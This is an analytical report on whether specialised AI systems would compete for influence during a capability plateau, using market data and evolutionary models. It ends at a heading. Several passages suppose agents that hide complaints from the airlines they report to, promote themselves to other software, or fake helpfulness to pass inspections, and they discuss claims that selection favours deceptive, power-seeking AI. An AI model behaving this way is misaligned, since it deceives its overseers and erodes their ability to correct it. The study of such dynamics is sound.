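# Would many specialised AI systems compete for influence if AI progress levelled off?

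## What is the scenario, and what would competing for influence mean?

Companies have improved artificial intelligence (AI) quickly for more than a decade, and many forecasts assume that this will continue until one system, or a handful, far exceeds human ability. In a different scenario, progress levels off. The best systems gain little further capability, the economy spends years absorbing existing AI, and many specialised systems rely on the same computing power and customers. Would those systems compete for influence, and would the competition favour the ones that seek power?

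JP Addison raised an early version of the problem on an online forum in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many systems or actors hold comparable power and no single one is in charge. If one system dominates, most things depend on whether its makers made it safe. With many systems, Addison worried more about races to the bottom, in which each company drops a precaution because its rivals have. Addison thought that if safe design cost 10% more, a trillion-dollar company would pay for it only under a lot of public pressure. A commenter replied that a slow transition also leaves time for small accidents, which could scare customers and regulators into demanding precautions. Both effects seem plausible, and which is larger depends on what the systems compete for and who picks the winners.

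Influence here means an AI system's control over compute (the chips and electricity that run AI), money, users, copies of itself, and decisions that people delegate to it. A system that approves refunds for forty airlines has more influence than one that approves them for two, regardless of its internal workings.

### The plateau

A plateau is a period when the best AI systems stop gaining much capability while prices, instructions and uses keep changing. There was no sign of one in December 2026. In November, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and had become harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) are speeding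 up AI research, and where their performance is still uneven. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI progress at OpenAI's rival Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

Forecasters disagree about how far this will go. Lifland and colleagues expect that, if nobody deliberately slows things down, at some point in 2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that popular extrapolations from test scores put the length of tasks AI can handle at 33 times what OpenAI's agents reliably manage in the company's own work. But Naam is disputing the level and speed of progress, and the same internal data still show growth from June to October, so they don't support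 the idea that a plateau had begun.

Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of four measures, but those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which lets developers train on them easily. Answers in customer service and negotiation are harder to check, so progress might well level off in some occupations and not in others.

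How could one come about at all? The fullest treatment is by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, who wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In "Progress Stalls" the best systems barely improve after 2025, and in "Progress Slows" they improve by increments. (In the other two, progress continues or accelerates.) The team attached no probabilities and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four. Several quite different causes could produce a stall:

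- Larger models and more training in step-by-step reasoning stop yielding gains, and no new invention takes their place.
- Developers run short of compute or power. The electricity that goes into training a leading model has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2011, and the estimates that Hobbs and colleagues cite have power supply starting to bind around 2030.
- Investors lose patience. The cost of the compute for training a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024, which somebody has to fund, and they will stop if customers do not value the results enough.
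- Governments halt development on purpose, for instance with a legal cap on capability, or by accident through rules written for another end. Public caution could have a similar effect.

The competition that follows would depend on why AI progress levelled off. If the cause were a power shortage, compute would be scarce and systems would depend on whoever rations it. A legal cap might leave chips plentiful and make customers the scarce resource. An investment slump would hurt systems that do not yet cover their costs and favour those with steady revenue.

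The OECD's stall scenario is already partly out of date. Its evidence ends in October 2025, and it has AI in 2030 completing, about half the time, software tasks that take a human expert four hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about twelve hours on METR's version of that measure. The estimate is rough, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (5.3 to 66 hours) is above four hours, so a plateau at the 2025 level is no longer possible. Hobbs and colleagues pictured stalled systems that need detailed prompting and constant review. If the plateau began in 2027 or later, agents would already work for long stretches with little supervision, which is a more worrying starting point for a contest over influence.

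Other planners have described similar futures. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a "Slow Burn" scenario in which progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, includes a "Plateau" scenario in which AI hits technical limits and the focus shifts to smaller, cheaper models tailored to local needs.

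### What keeps changing

Hobbs and colleagues compare this scenario to the history of passenger aircraft. Cruising speeds rose steeply from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at around 500 knots because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. Airlines kept competing after that over fares, routes, seats and airport slots, and some went out of business.

AI companies on a plateau would have similar options. They could rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions a system reads before each job. They could also fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of examples, or connect it to new tools, such as a booking system or a company's accounts. Distribution would vary too, because a system preinstalled in popular office software reaches users that a better rival may never reach.

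AI prices would probably keep falling for a while. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), an OECD paper, reports that a quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Fast progress drove part of that fall, so prices might fall more slowly during a plateau. Still, according to research that Hobbs and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If bigger models were no longer worth building, developers could use similar savings to make copies cheaper, which would lead to many more copies.

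### Purpose-built systems and slow takeoff

A purpose-built system is an AI system made or adapted for one job or a narrow range of jobs. It may be a small model trained from scratch to read X-rays, or a large general model, rented and given a long prompt about an airline's refund policy and access to the airline's bookings. Two rival products can therefore use the same model and differ only in what their makers have added to it.

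The last part of the scenario is how fast the economy changes. "Takeoff" usually means AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3%, which is closer to what the world is used to, doubling takes more than twenty years. Christiano's takeoff is therefore slow only compared with one in which a single breakthrough arrives in an economy that AI has hardly affected. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* also objects that Christiano's kind of takeoff is really smooth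 rather than slow, and that a smooth takeoff need not take more calendar time.

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, so somebody builds it sooner, and that a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would already transform the world. The historical record mostly fits this pattern. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found possible cases only before 3000 BC.

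A plateau does not always fit with a slow takeoff, because Christiano described growth that keeps accelerating, and a plateau removes one cause of that acceleration. If capabilities froze permanently at a modest level, output might never double in four years, and his test could not be applied. The two are compatible if AI systems hardly improve after they become good enough to reorganise whole industries, and businesses then need years to do the reorganising. For the question of competition, the exact growth rate matters less than having years in which many AI systems of similar ability work side by side and people can watch what happens and respond. The rest of this report uses "slow takeoff" in that looser sense.

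### Three meanings of "compete"

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each sell an agent that talks to airline passengers, rebooks their flights and issues refunds. Both agents run on the same general model, which the companies rent. In what sense do the agents compete?

On the simplest view, the competitors are Alder and Birch rather than their agents. Alder's managers cut the price, hire a better sales team and advertise shorter waiting times. The agent is the product they sell, like a vacuum cleaner. When Alder wins a contract, its agent gains influence because it now decides refunds for another airline's passengers, but people at Alder chose the strategy.

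Selection is also at work, and it needs no strategy. It changes a population because some variants stay in use and spread more than others. Each company runs many variants of its agent. Some apologise more, some refund less, and some pass difficult callers to human staff sooner. Airlines keep the variants whose figures look good, and engineers reuse those prompts for the next client. Suppose two variants start with 1,000 deployments each, and one grows by 10% a quarter and the other by 2%. After three years, the faster-growing one makes up about 71% of the total, even if nobody ever compared the two.

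Selection of this kind happens even among molecules, which want nothing. In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) describes test-tube experiments in which strands of RNA copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. When the mixture contained a chemical that interfered with copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original strand every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Whether the mutant did better depended on its environment, and the same is true of Alder's variants, whose environment consists largely of what airlines measure.

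An agent competes in the full human sense only if it has aims of its own and pursues influence to serve them. Such an agent might leave complaints out of its weekly summary so that the airline renews the contract, or slip advice to keep using it into the notes it leaves for other software. Doing so against the wishes of the people responsible for it would be power-seeking. (Whether purpose-built systems would have such aims is a separate question.) Influence-seeking is broader and covers any behaviour that tends to expand a system's influence, intended or not.

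The three can look identical from outside. Birch's agent might begin to pass fewer callers to human staff, and so make more decisions itself. A manager may have told it to do this to save the client money. Or perhaps nobody told it to, but variants with this habit cost less per call, so engineers kept copying them. Or the agent may be trying to make itself hard to replace. Birch can fix the problem by changing an instruction in the first case and the measure of success in the second. Neither fix is dependable in the third case, because an agent with that aim could look for another way to achieve it.

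The processes can also influence one another. Rivalry between companies determines what they measure, which in turn determines which variants spread. The claim that selection favours selfish systems adds a further step, that the spread of variants determines which aims spread, and this step is the most disputed.

### Lewontin's conditions

A population of products literally evolves while it meets the three principles to which Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory. Individuals in the population differ (variation). Those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential fitness, or differential propagation). And the fitness of parents correlates with that of their offspring (heredity). The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. He also offers two rewordings,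 because biologists use such summaries for two different purposes.

AI products easily meet the first two principles. Alder's many prompts, fine-tuned models, tools and price plans provide variation, which a plateau in capability does not remove. Differential propagation happens each time an airline renews one agent and cancels another, or an engineer copies a setup that worked.

Heredity is less straightforward. Lewontin specified no mechanism for it, and noted that a population would evolve just as well through cultural inheritance as through genes. An engineer supplies a mechanism by starting version 8 from the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), prompts and code of version 7, or by training a new model on transcripts of the old one's calls. But for the principle to apply, later versions must tend to inherit their predecessors' success as well as resemble them. If Birch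 replaces the underlying model every few months, and an agent's success depends mostly on that model, then being descended from a popular agent gives little advantage. That is roughly the situation while progress is fast. On a plateau there is less reason to swap models, and a company's accumulated prompts, data and fine-tuning would explain more of the difference between a good agent and a bad one. So a plateau would probably strengthen heredity, and with it the case for treating successive versions as a lineage.

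Scarcity is not one of the three principles. In Lewontin's example, two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster makes up a growing share of the population, although neither takes anything from the other. The two variants that grew by 10% and 2% were in the same position. Selection among AI systems can therefore happen during a boom, when every vendor is gaining customers. Scarcity adds rivalry in the stricter sense, where Alder's gain is Birch's loss. The scenario includes scarcity because compute is limited and the number of airlines is finite.

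It is also unclear what counts as the individual. Lewontin argued that the principles apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, from molecules to populations, and that selection at one level can work against selection at another. In the mould *Aspergillus*, for example, a defective particle spreads inside cells by suppressing the normal kind, but cells left with only the defective kind die. Similarly, a prompt that refuses most refunds might spread between teams at Birch because it makes each call look cheap, while angering passengers and causing Birch's airlines to switch to Alder.

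## Would a plateau leave many specialised systems or a few general ones?

A plateau would probably leave both, with thousands of specialised products running on a much smaller number of general models. It is harder to say how many of those products would compete, because products that share a model are not fully independent and those that do different jobs may have no customers in common.

### Drexler's services model

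Discussions of very advanced AI have often pictured a single agent pursuing goals in the world. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that the same level of ability could come from a large collection of services, none of which does everything. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a short reference page on the idea, defines a service as an AI system that does a particular job with a limited result, and needs only limited time and resources to do it. Translating a book is a service, even if doing it well takes a deep knowledge of history and engineering. Making as much money as possible, indefinitely, is not. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could keep expanding into new kinds of work. (Whether bounded services would have goals is a separate question.)

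Drexler's case rested largely on how engineers already worked. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate parts for vision, planning, speech recognition and working out what the passengers mean, and engineers can train each part in depth. He doubted that training one system without separate parts on everything would do better. He asked what inputs such a system would take, and what would count as success, if it had to drive, make witty conversation and do AI research. At the time, researchers struggled to get a system to apply what it had learned in one video game even to a similar one.

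Drexler also pointed out that AI systems can pool what they learn. If N cars combine their driving records, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and each car bears 1/N of the cost of training. A car that learned only from its own trips couldn't keep up. This is an argument from economies of scale, though Drexler applied it within a single task, not across tasks. He acknowledged that building so many different systems might cost too much, but replied that developers make broad systems by combining narrower parts.

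### The case for general models

Drexler published his report at the start of 2019, just before OpenAI released GPT-2, an early general language model. Developers have since found that one large model, trained once on a broad range of data, can do well on most tasks after a little adaptation. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, argues that this changes the economics because tasks now share nearly all of the cost. In its invented example, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so ten tasks cost $10 trillion. With a general model that costs $999 billion and adaptations that cost $1 billion each, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten together cost only $1.009 trillion.

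Few companies can afford a fixed cost of that kind, so the essay predicts that only a handful will supply general models at any one time, and that a company using a hundredth of the leader's training compute would have practically no customers. It still predicts specialised systems, because large models are expensive to run. A translation service doesn't need all the abilities that an AI chief executive would, so its owner would adapt a general model and then shrink it as far as the job allows.

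AI might also escape some of the limits on the size of human organisations. In a speculative essay from January 2026, Beren notes that internal coordination problems eventually limit how much companies and empires benefit from scale. AI systems could exchange their internal states directly, far faster than people talk, so they might keep gaining from size for longer. But a huge organisation of AI systems could still divide its work among specialised parts, as large companies do. Beren's point is more about the number of owners than the number of kinds of system.

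### When a specialised system pays for itself

The choice between a general and a specialised system for a job depends partly on cost. Suppose a company can rent a general model for $10 per 1,000 tasks, or spend $40,000 building a specialised system that costs $2 per 1,000 tasks to run. The specialised system saves $8 per 1,000 tasks, so it breaks even after 5 million tasks.

The company has to complete those 5 million tasks before the system becomes obsolete. If a better general model overtakes it in 6 months, the company needs about 833,000 tasks a month. If a plateau lets the system last 36 months, it needs about 139,000. A business with 300,000 tasks a month would therefore build its own system if there were a plateau and rent the general model if there weren't. A plateau favours specialisation because it gives companies longer to recover a fixed cost, which makes smaller markets worth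 serving.

How quickly do AI systems lose ground at present? Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing a single setting. The median leading model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and had about 4% of it left after a year. The models had not changed and their prices had hardly moved. Newer rivals from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. (The market grew about twelvefold in the meantime, so a typical model that was still on sale after a year earned roughly as much as before.)

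Zhang and colleagues found that a simple formula fits these declines. A model with a small market share loses that share at a rate roughly equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability multiplied by the growth in rivals' capability. For programming, the formula predicts a loss of about 6% a week, which would halve the share in 12 weeks. The measured decline was somewhat faster, with a half-life of nine weeks. If rivals improved a tenth as fast, the formula would give a half-life of more than two years. Nobody has observed the market with improvement that slow, and the data cover general models sold to buyers who can easily leave. Still, the formula makes the jump from 6 months to 36 in the example look reasonable.

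Cheaper computing could reverse much of this. Suppose running costs fell by 80% during the plateau, about as much as the OECD's price index has already fallen:

| Case | General model, per 1,000 tasks | Specialised system, per 1,000 tasks | Build cost | Useful life | Tasks a month to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | $10 | $2 | $40,000 | 6 months | 833,000 |
| Plateau | $10 | $2 | $40,000 | 36 months | 139,000 |
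| Plateau, running costs fall 80% | $2 | $0.40 | $40,000 | 36 months | 694,000 |
| Plateau, running and building costs fall 80% | $2 | $0.40 | $8,000 | 36 months | 139,000 |

If only running costs fall, the specialised system saves $1.60 per 1,000 tasks instead of $8, and most of the benefit of a longer life disappears. If building costs fall at the same rate, the full benefit remains. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the $40,000 building cost goes mainly on computing, which gets cheaper, or on experts who label examples and check results.

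Sellers of general models could also cut prices for customers tempted to leave. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, presents a pricing model in which low-value users move to cheap open models, high-value users stay with premium ones, and the seller does best by offering lower prices to those in between. Sellers on OpenRouter have seldom cut prices so far. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks a model version was on sale, and that for important versions they rose as often as they fell. Companies competed by releasing better models instead. A plateau would remove that option, so price cuts would probably become more common.

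General models would also still be used for jobs that are too rare or too varied to justify a separate system. An office assistant might deal with a lease, a broken printer and a visa form in one morning, and nobody will spend $40,000 on a specialised system for each.

However, fast progress hurts specialised systems less than the example suggests, because a company rarely has to start again from nothing. It can use its existing training examples and tests to adapt the next general model. If the first build costs $40,000 and each of five rebuilds over three years costs $10,000, the company needs about 313,000 tasks a month to break even, instead of 833,000. Companies that make general models also keep some of the value of their earlier work. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model version loses nearly all its value within a year, while the capability that its developer carries into later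 versions loses roughly 40 to 50%. A plateau would therefore speed up a kind of specialisation that already happens.

### How concentrated AI use is today

The market is concentrated by revenue. The ten largest model versions on OpenRouter account for 88% of paid revenue in the median week, according to Zhang and colleagues. The leaders change often, though. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025, but its share fell by three quarters in four weeks after Anthropic released a successor that February. OpenRouter's data leave out much of the market, including large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own consumer products.

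In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. They also found frequent turnover among the leaders, and no single model dominated across uses. But they found that most firms did the bulk of their work with one model and seemed to try others mainly as experiments.

The natural starting point for many specialised systems is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, adapt and run. These models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, stayed below 30%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, suggests this is partly because buyers use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for high-volume tasks where less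 is at stake. The low share counts against the break-even example. If a price 90% lower doesn't win over most buyers, they must care about things the example leaves out, perhaps reliability or the trouble of switching.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Their share then shrank as volunteers and small groups joined in. Concentration rose again in 2025 as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen grew. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese ones had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%.

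Many of the downloaded models are small. The median one in 2025 had about 400 million weights, against a mean of about 20 billion. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on the same site, and the most downloaded was a narrow system that detects explicit images. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because one download might serve a million people or nobody. Longpre and colleagues cite other research that attributes 80% of usage and 95% of revenue to closed models. Narrow systems are therefore already numerous, but most of the money goes to a few general ones.

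### Products that share a model

Many of these models are also related. Laufer and colleagues reconstructed family trees by recording which model each developer had started from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants in a tree spanning five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were compressed copies. Only two, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

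Models in the trees appear to be specialising, since derived models usually list fewer languages than their parents and drift towards English. Siblings also resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. Random copying errors would make them resemble their parent more, so developers are probably making similar changes in response to similar demands. The comparison is based on each model's published description, such as its licence, languages and task, not its behaviour. Google's Gemma licence restricts certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derived model to pass on its terms, but when descendants change licence, they most often switch to one without such restrictions.

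The number of competitors in a model family depends on whether researchers credit downloads of an adapted model to whoever adapted it or to whoever made the original. Longpre and colleagues use both methods for different purposes. The choice matters because groups that mainly repackage other people's models account for over 22% of recent downloads.

Suppose 1,000 equally popular products run on four general models, which support 500, 300, 150 and 50 of them. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same index. For the products, the index is 0.001, which corresponds to 1,000 competitors. For the models, it is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, which corresponds to about 2.7.

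For prices and customer service, 1,000 is the better number. Alder and Birch, the two imaginary companies whose airline agents run on the same rented model, can still undercut each other. Companies can even compete while selling an identical model. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, tested six open models at competing hosting companies and found that the same model differed sharply in quality, speed, availability and price from one company to another. One company's copy performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning.

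For anything that comes from the weights, 2.7 is the more accurate figure. If the shared model tends to sound more certain than it should, both companies' agents may well do the same. Switching between them then wouldn't help an airline, and selection couldn't remove the problem, because the agents wouldn't differ in this respect. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* similarly argues that problems in a base model could spread through the whole economy, although having few base models also makes them easier to control. The model's owner has power over both companies, because it can raise what it charges them or launch its own airline agent. Copies of one model might also cooperate more readily than unrelated systems.

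A plateau could increase or reduce the number of general models. Lagging companies would have time to catch up with a leader that had stopped improving, and open-weight models might catch up too. But if the plateau began because investors lost patience, some developers would close, possibly leaving fewer general models than today.

### Niches

Even fully independent systems compete only if they need some of the same things. Ecologists call the conditions and resources that a species needs its niche. According to the principle of competitive exclusion, when two species depend on exactly the same scarce resource in the same place, the one that uses it slightly better eventually displaces the other. The biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated this in the 1930s with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. Two species each did well alone, but one died out when he put them in the same tube. Another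 pair survived together because they fed in different parts of the tube.

A system that reads X-rays and one that prepares tax returns resemble the pair that survived. They have no customers in common, so selling one doesn't reduce sales of the other, but they do share suppliers of compute. Suppose compute accounts for 5% of the tax service's price, and a boom in medical imaging raises the price of compute by 40%. The tax service's costs would rise by 2% of its price, which is a minor problem. If compute accounted for half of its price, its costs would rise by 20% of its price, and it might lose customers or close. Competition between distant niches would therefore be strongest if the plateau came from a shortage of chips or electricity.

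Two AI systems that read X-rays compete directly when their sellers bid for the same hospital contract. A general model that can read X-rays and prepare tax returns competes in both markets, and a cut in its price could take customers from the specialised systems in each. Its owner could also use profits from one market to pay for discounts in the other.

Exclusion is stronger in some markets than in others. Zhang and colleagues measured capability on a scale built from many tests. Their estimates imply that, at equal prices, an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share by about 20 in programming and by less than 2 in trivia. A slightly worse programming model soon loses most of its users, while a mediocre trivia model can survive for years. Leading models also decline faster in programming, where their share halves in nine weeks, than in role-play (29 weeks) or health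 (38 weeks). They found no decline in translation, but they think this is partly because translators were still adopting the models during the period they measured.

If AI progress levelled off, rival systems would tend to become equally capable, and they would have to differ in other ways to avoid being driven out of the market. An X-ray system might have regulatory approval that its rivals lack, or be the only one that works with a hospital's older scanners. With no such difference, the cheapest system would tend to win. Buyers can also bring systems that do different jobs into competition. If a hospital group decides to get its imaging, billing and accounts from a single vendor, systems for each of those jobs become rivals for the same contract.

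## How does selection change a population of competing systems?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that companies will keep and copy whichever AI systems help them beat their rivals, and that those systems will tend to deceive and seek power. The argument is almost entirely verbal. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He pointed out that biology and economics have many formal models of such processes, and asked why Hendrycks hadn't built one.

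The standard models show how quickly a small advantage grows, how much policing it takes to stop that growth, and when aggression benefits the aggressor. They can't be used to predict which traits would win. The figures in the examples are invented and only illustrate the calculations.

### The replicator equation

Suppose Alder, one of the two imaginary companies that sell airline agents, has a variant that promotes itself. It urges passengers to ask for it next time, and its weekly reports to the airline dwell on its successes. Airlines therefore keep and copy it slightly more often than ordinary variants. The replicator equation gives its share of all deployments one cycle later:

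p′ = p × w ÷ w̄

Here p is the variant's share now and p′ is its share after one cycle, which is a week in this example. The variant's fitness, w, is the average number of deployments that each current deployment leaves a week later, and w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. A variant gains share when its fitness is above that average and loses share when it is below.

Suppose ordinary variants have a fitness of 1, and the self-promoting one has a fitness of 1.05 and starts with 1% of deployments. Average fitness is 0.01 × 1.05 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.0005, so after a week the variant's share is 1% × 1.05 ÷ 1.0005, or about 1.05%, a change nobody would notice. But the ratio of self-promoting to ordinary deployments grows by 5% every week. It rises from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1, when the variant makes up half the population, in ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 94 weeks (ln is the natural logarithm).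 Growth looks slow for most of that time, and after 47 weeks the variant has only 9% of deployments.

The systems don't need to copy themselves for any of this to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes an imitation rule that leads to the same equation. Each player compares its latest result with that of another player chosen at random. If the other player did better, the first switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Engineers at Birch, Alder's rival, would do roughly this if they copied whatever worked for Alder.

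*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for a model in which random shocks hit whole families of AI systems. The expected time for a rare type to overtake a common one is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage, divided by its advantage in growth rate. How many years this takes depends heavily on the length of a cycle, which is a full round of training and deployment. The paper puts a cycle at months to a year. If a cycle takes three months, 94 cycles take more than 23 years. In some of the paper's simulations, the population needed a median of 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to the mix that selection favoured.

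A weekly cycle is plausible for prompts, which an engineer can rewrite in an afternoon, but not for the weights of a large model. So if a plateau lasted only a few years, selection would probably act mainly on prompts, settings and light fine-tuning.

### How a plateau changes the sums

Now suppose that a much better model comes out after 26 weeks, and every company replaces its agents with new ones that don't inherit the self-promoting trait. By then the variant has reached only about 3.5%, and it loses even that. On a plateau no such replacement arrives, and the advantage keeps compounding:

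| Weekly growth advantage | Share at start | After 26 weeks | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 1% | 3.5% | 11% | 62% | 95% |
| 10% | 1% | 11% | 59% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

A plateau makes the most difference to medium-sized advantages. A variant with a 10% advantage increases its share substantially even in 26 weeks, while one with a 1% advantage needs almost nine years to reach half the population, and a plateau might not last that long.

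Hendrycks argues that rapid development doesn't undermine inheritance, because each version still resembles the one before, however quickly it follows. Whether he is right depends on how much engineers carry over to each new model. If a new model arrives every 26 weeks and about 29% of the self-promoting agents' successors keep the trait, each replacement returns the trait to its original 1% share of the population. If more than that keep it, the trait becomes more common with every new model. If half keep it, the trait's share reaches about 8% after two years, compared with 62% on a plateau with no new models. Fast progress therefore slows this kind of selection a lot, but stops it only if most successors lose the trait.

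*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much compute each system gets. Fitness is whatever people reward with compute. If successors can differ radically from their parents, average fitness needn't rise and can even fall to zero. But Harris proves that average fitness converges on the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of leaving an exact copy that only ever produces more exact copies.

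A plateau would probably bring both conditions closer to being met, because capability would stop rising and companies would have less reason to swap models. But Harris's result is about what happens eventually, so it doesn't show how far selection would get in five years.

### Catching the variant

Owners can also act against a trait they dislike. If they catch and withdraw each self-promoting deployment with probability q per week, the variant's fitness falls to 1.05 × (1 − q). The variant spreads only if its fitness is above 1, which requires q to be below about 4.8%, so catching one in twenty each week would be enough to stop the spread. At a q of 3%, the variant still spreads, but it takes about 251 weeks to reach half the population instead of 94.

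Frequent checks are far more effective than occasional ones. A single yearly check would have to remove about 92% of the variant's copies to cancel a year of growth. The calculation assumes that inspectors never withdraw an ordinary agent by mistake. If they withdrew ordinary agents at the same rate as the variant, the checks would not change the variant's advantage.

Harsh penalties for selfishness can favour systems that fake helpfulness over those that are helpful. Lo and Zhao give an example in which inspectors misjudge 10% of systems, and the penalty is a percentage cut in the copying of any system they judge to be selfish. Being helpful reduces a system's growth by 10%, and faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%. If the penalty is below about 12%, openly selfish systems grow fastest. Between about 12% and 56%, helpful systems do. Above about 56%, fakers grow fastest, because inspectors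 penalise some helpful systems by mistake, while the example assumes that fakers always pass.

The upper limit depends on how often inspectors are wrong. With the same costs but an error rate of 5%, the limit under Lo and Zhao's formula is above 100%, so no penalty would be too harsh. In this example at least, an owner would do better to spend money on more accurate inspections than on tougher punishment. This assumes that fakers' costs stay the same, but better inspections might well raise those costs, which would strengthen the conclusion.

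### The Price equation

The replicator equation tracks the share of each variant. The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, tracks the average of any measurable trait, and separates selection from changes that happen during copying. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

In this equation, z is how much of the trait a system has, z̄ is the population's average, and Δz̄ is how much that average changes in one cycle. Fitness, w, is now relative, meaning the number of copies a system leaves divided by the population's average. The first term, Cov(w, z), is selection. It is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. In the second term, which Gardner calls transmission, Δz is the difference in the trait between a system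 and its copies, and E means the average across all systems.

In an example population of ten systems, two promote themselves (z = 1) and eight don't (z = 0). The self-promoters leave 1.5 copies each and the others leave 1. The next population therefore has 3 self-promoters out of 11, so their share rises from 20% to 27.3%.

The equation gives the same answer. Average fitness is 1.1, so the self-promoters' relative fitness is 1.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.364. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of their averages, which is 0.2 × 1.364 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.073. If copying is perfect, the transmission term is zero, so the covariance accounts for the whole rise of 7.3 percentage points.

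To hold the self-promoters' share at 20%, owners have to make the transmission term equal −0.073. If they retrain a fraction d of the self-promoters' copies so that those copies lose the trait, the term is −0.2 × 1.364 × d, so they have to retrain about 27% of the copies in every cycle. If they deleted copies instead, they would have to delete a third, because a retrained copy adds to the number of ordinary systems and a deleted one doesn't.

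The covariance also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best relates fitness to the trait. Selection therefore stops if the trait brings no advantage or if every system has the same amount of it. The second condition is why selection can't remove a habit that every airline agent gets from the same underlying model.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation as formal justification for applying Darwin's theory to AI. The equation applies very widely. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* uses it outside biology, to study language change, and notes that it covers learning, culture and unfaithful copying. But as Gardner stresses, the equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so by itself it predicts nothing. Some critics compare it to the footballer's joke that the way to win is to score more goals than the other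 team. Gardner replies that a child new to football needs to know exactly this.

That seems a fair defence, but it doesn't help Hendrycks's main claim. The equation shows that selection will spread selfishness if selfish systems leave more copies, but not whether they do. Researchers have to measure that, and have begun to in experiments with populations of AI agents. Even a positive covariance wouldn't prove that the trait caused the success. Alder's self-promoting variant might have spread because Alder happened to install it first at the fastest-growing airline.

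### A contest over compute

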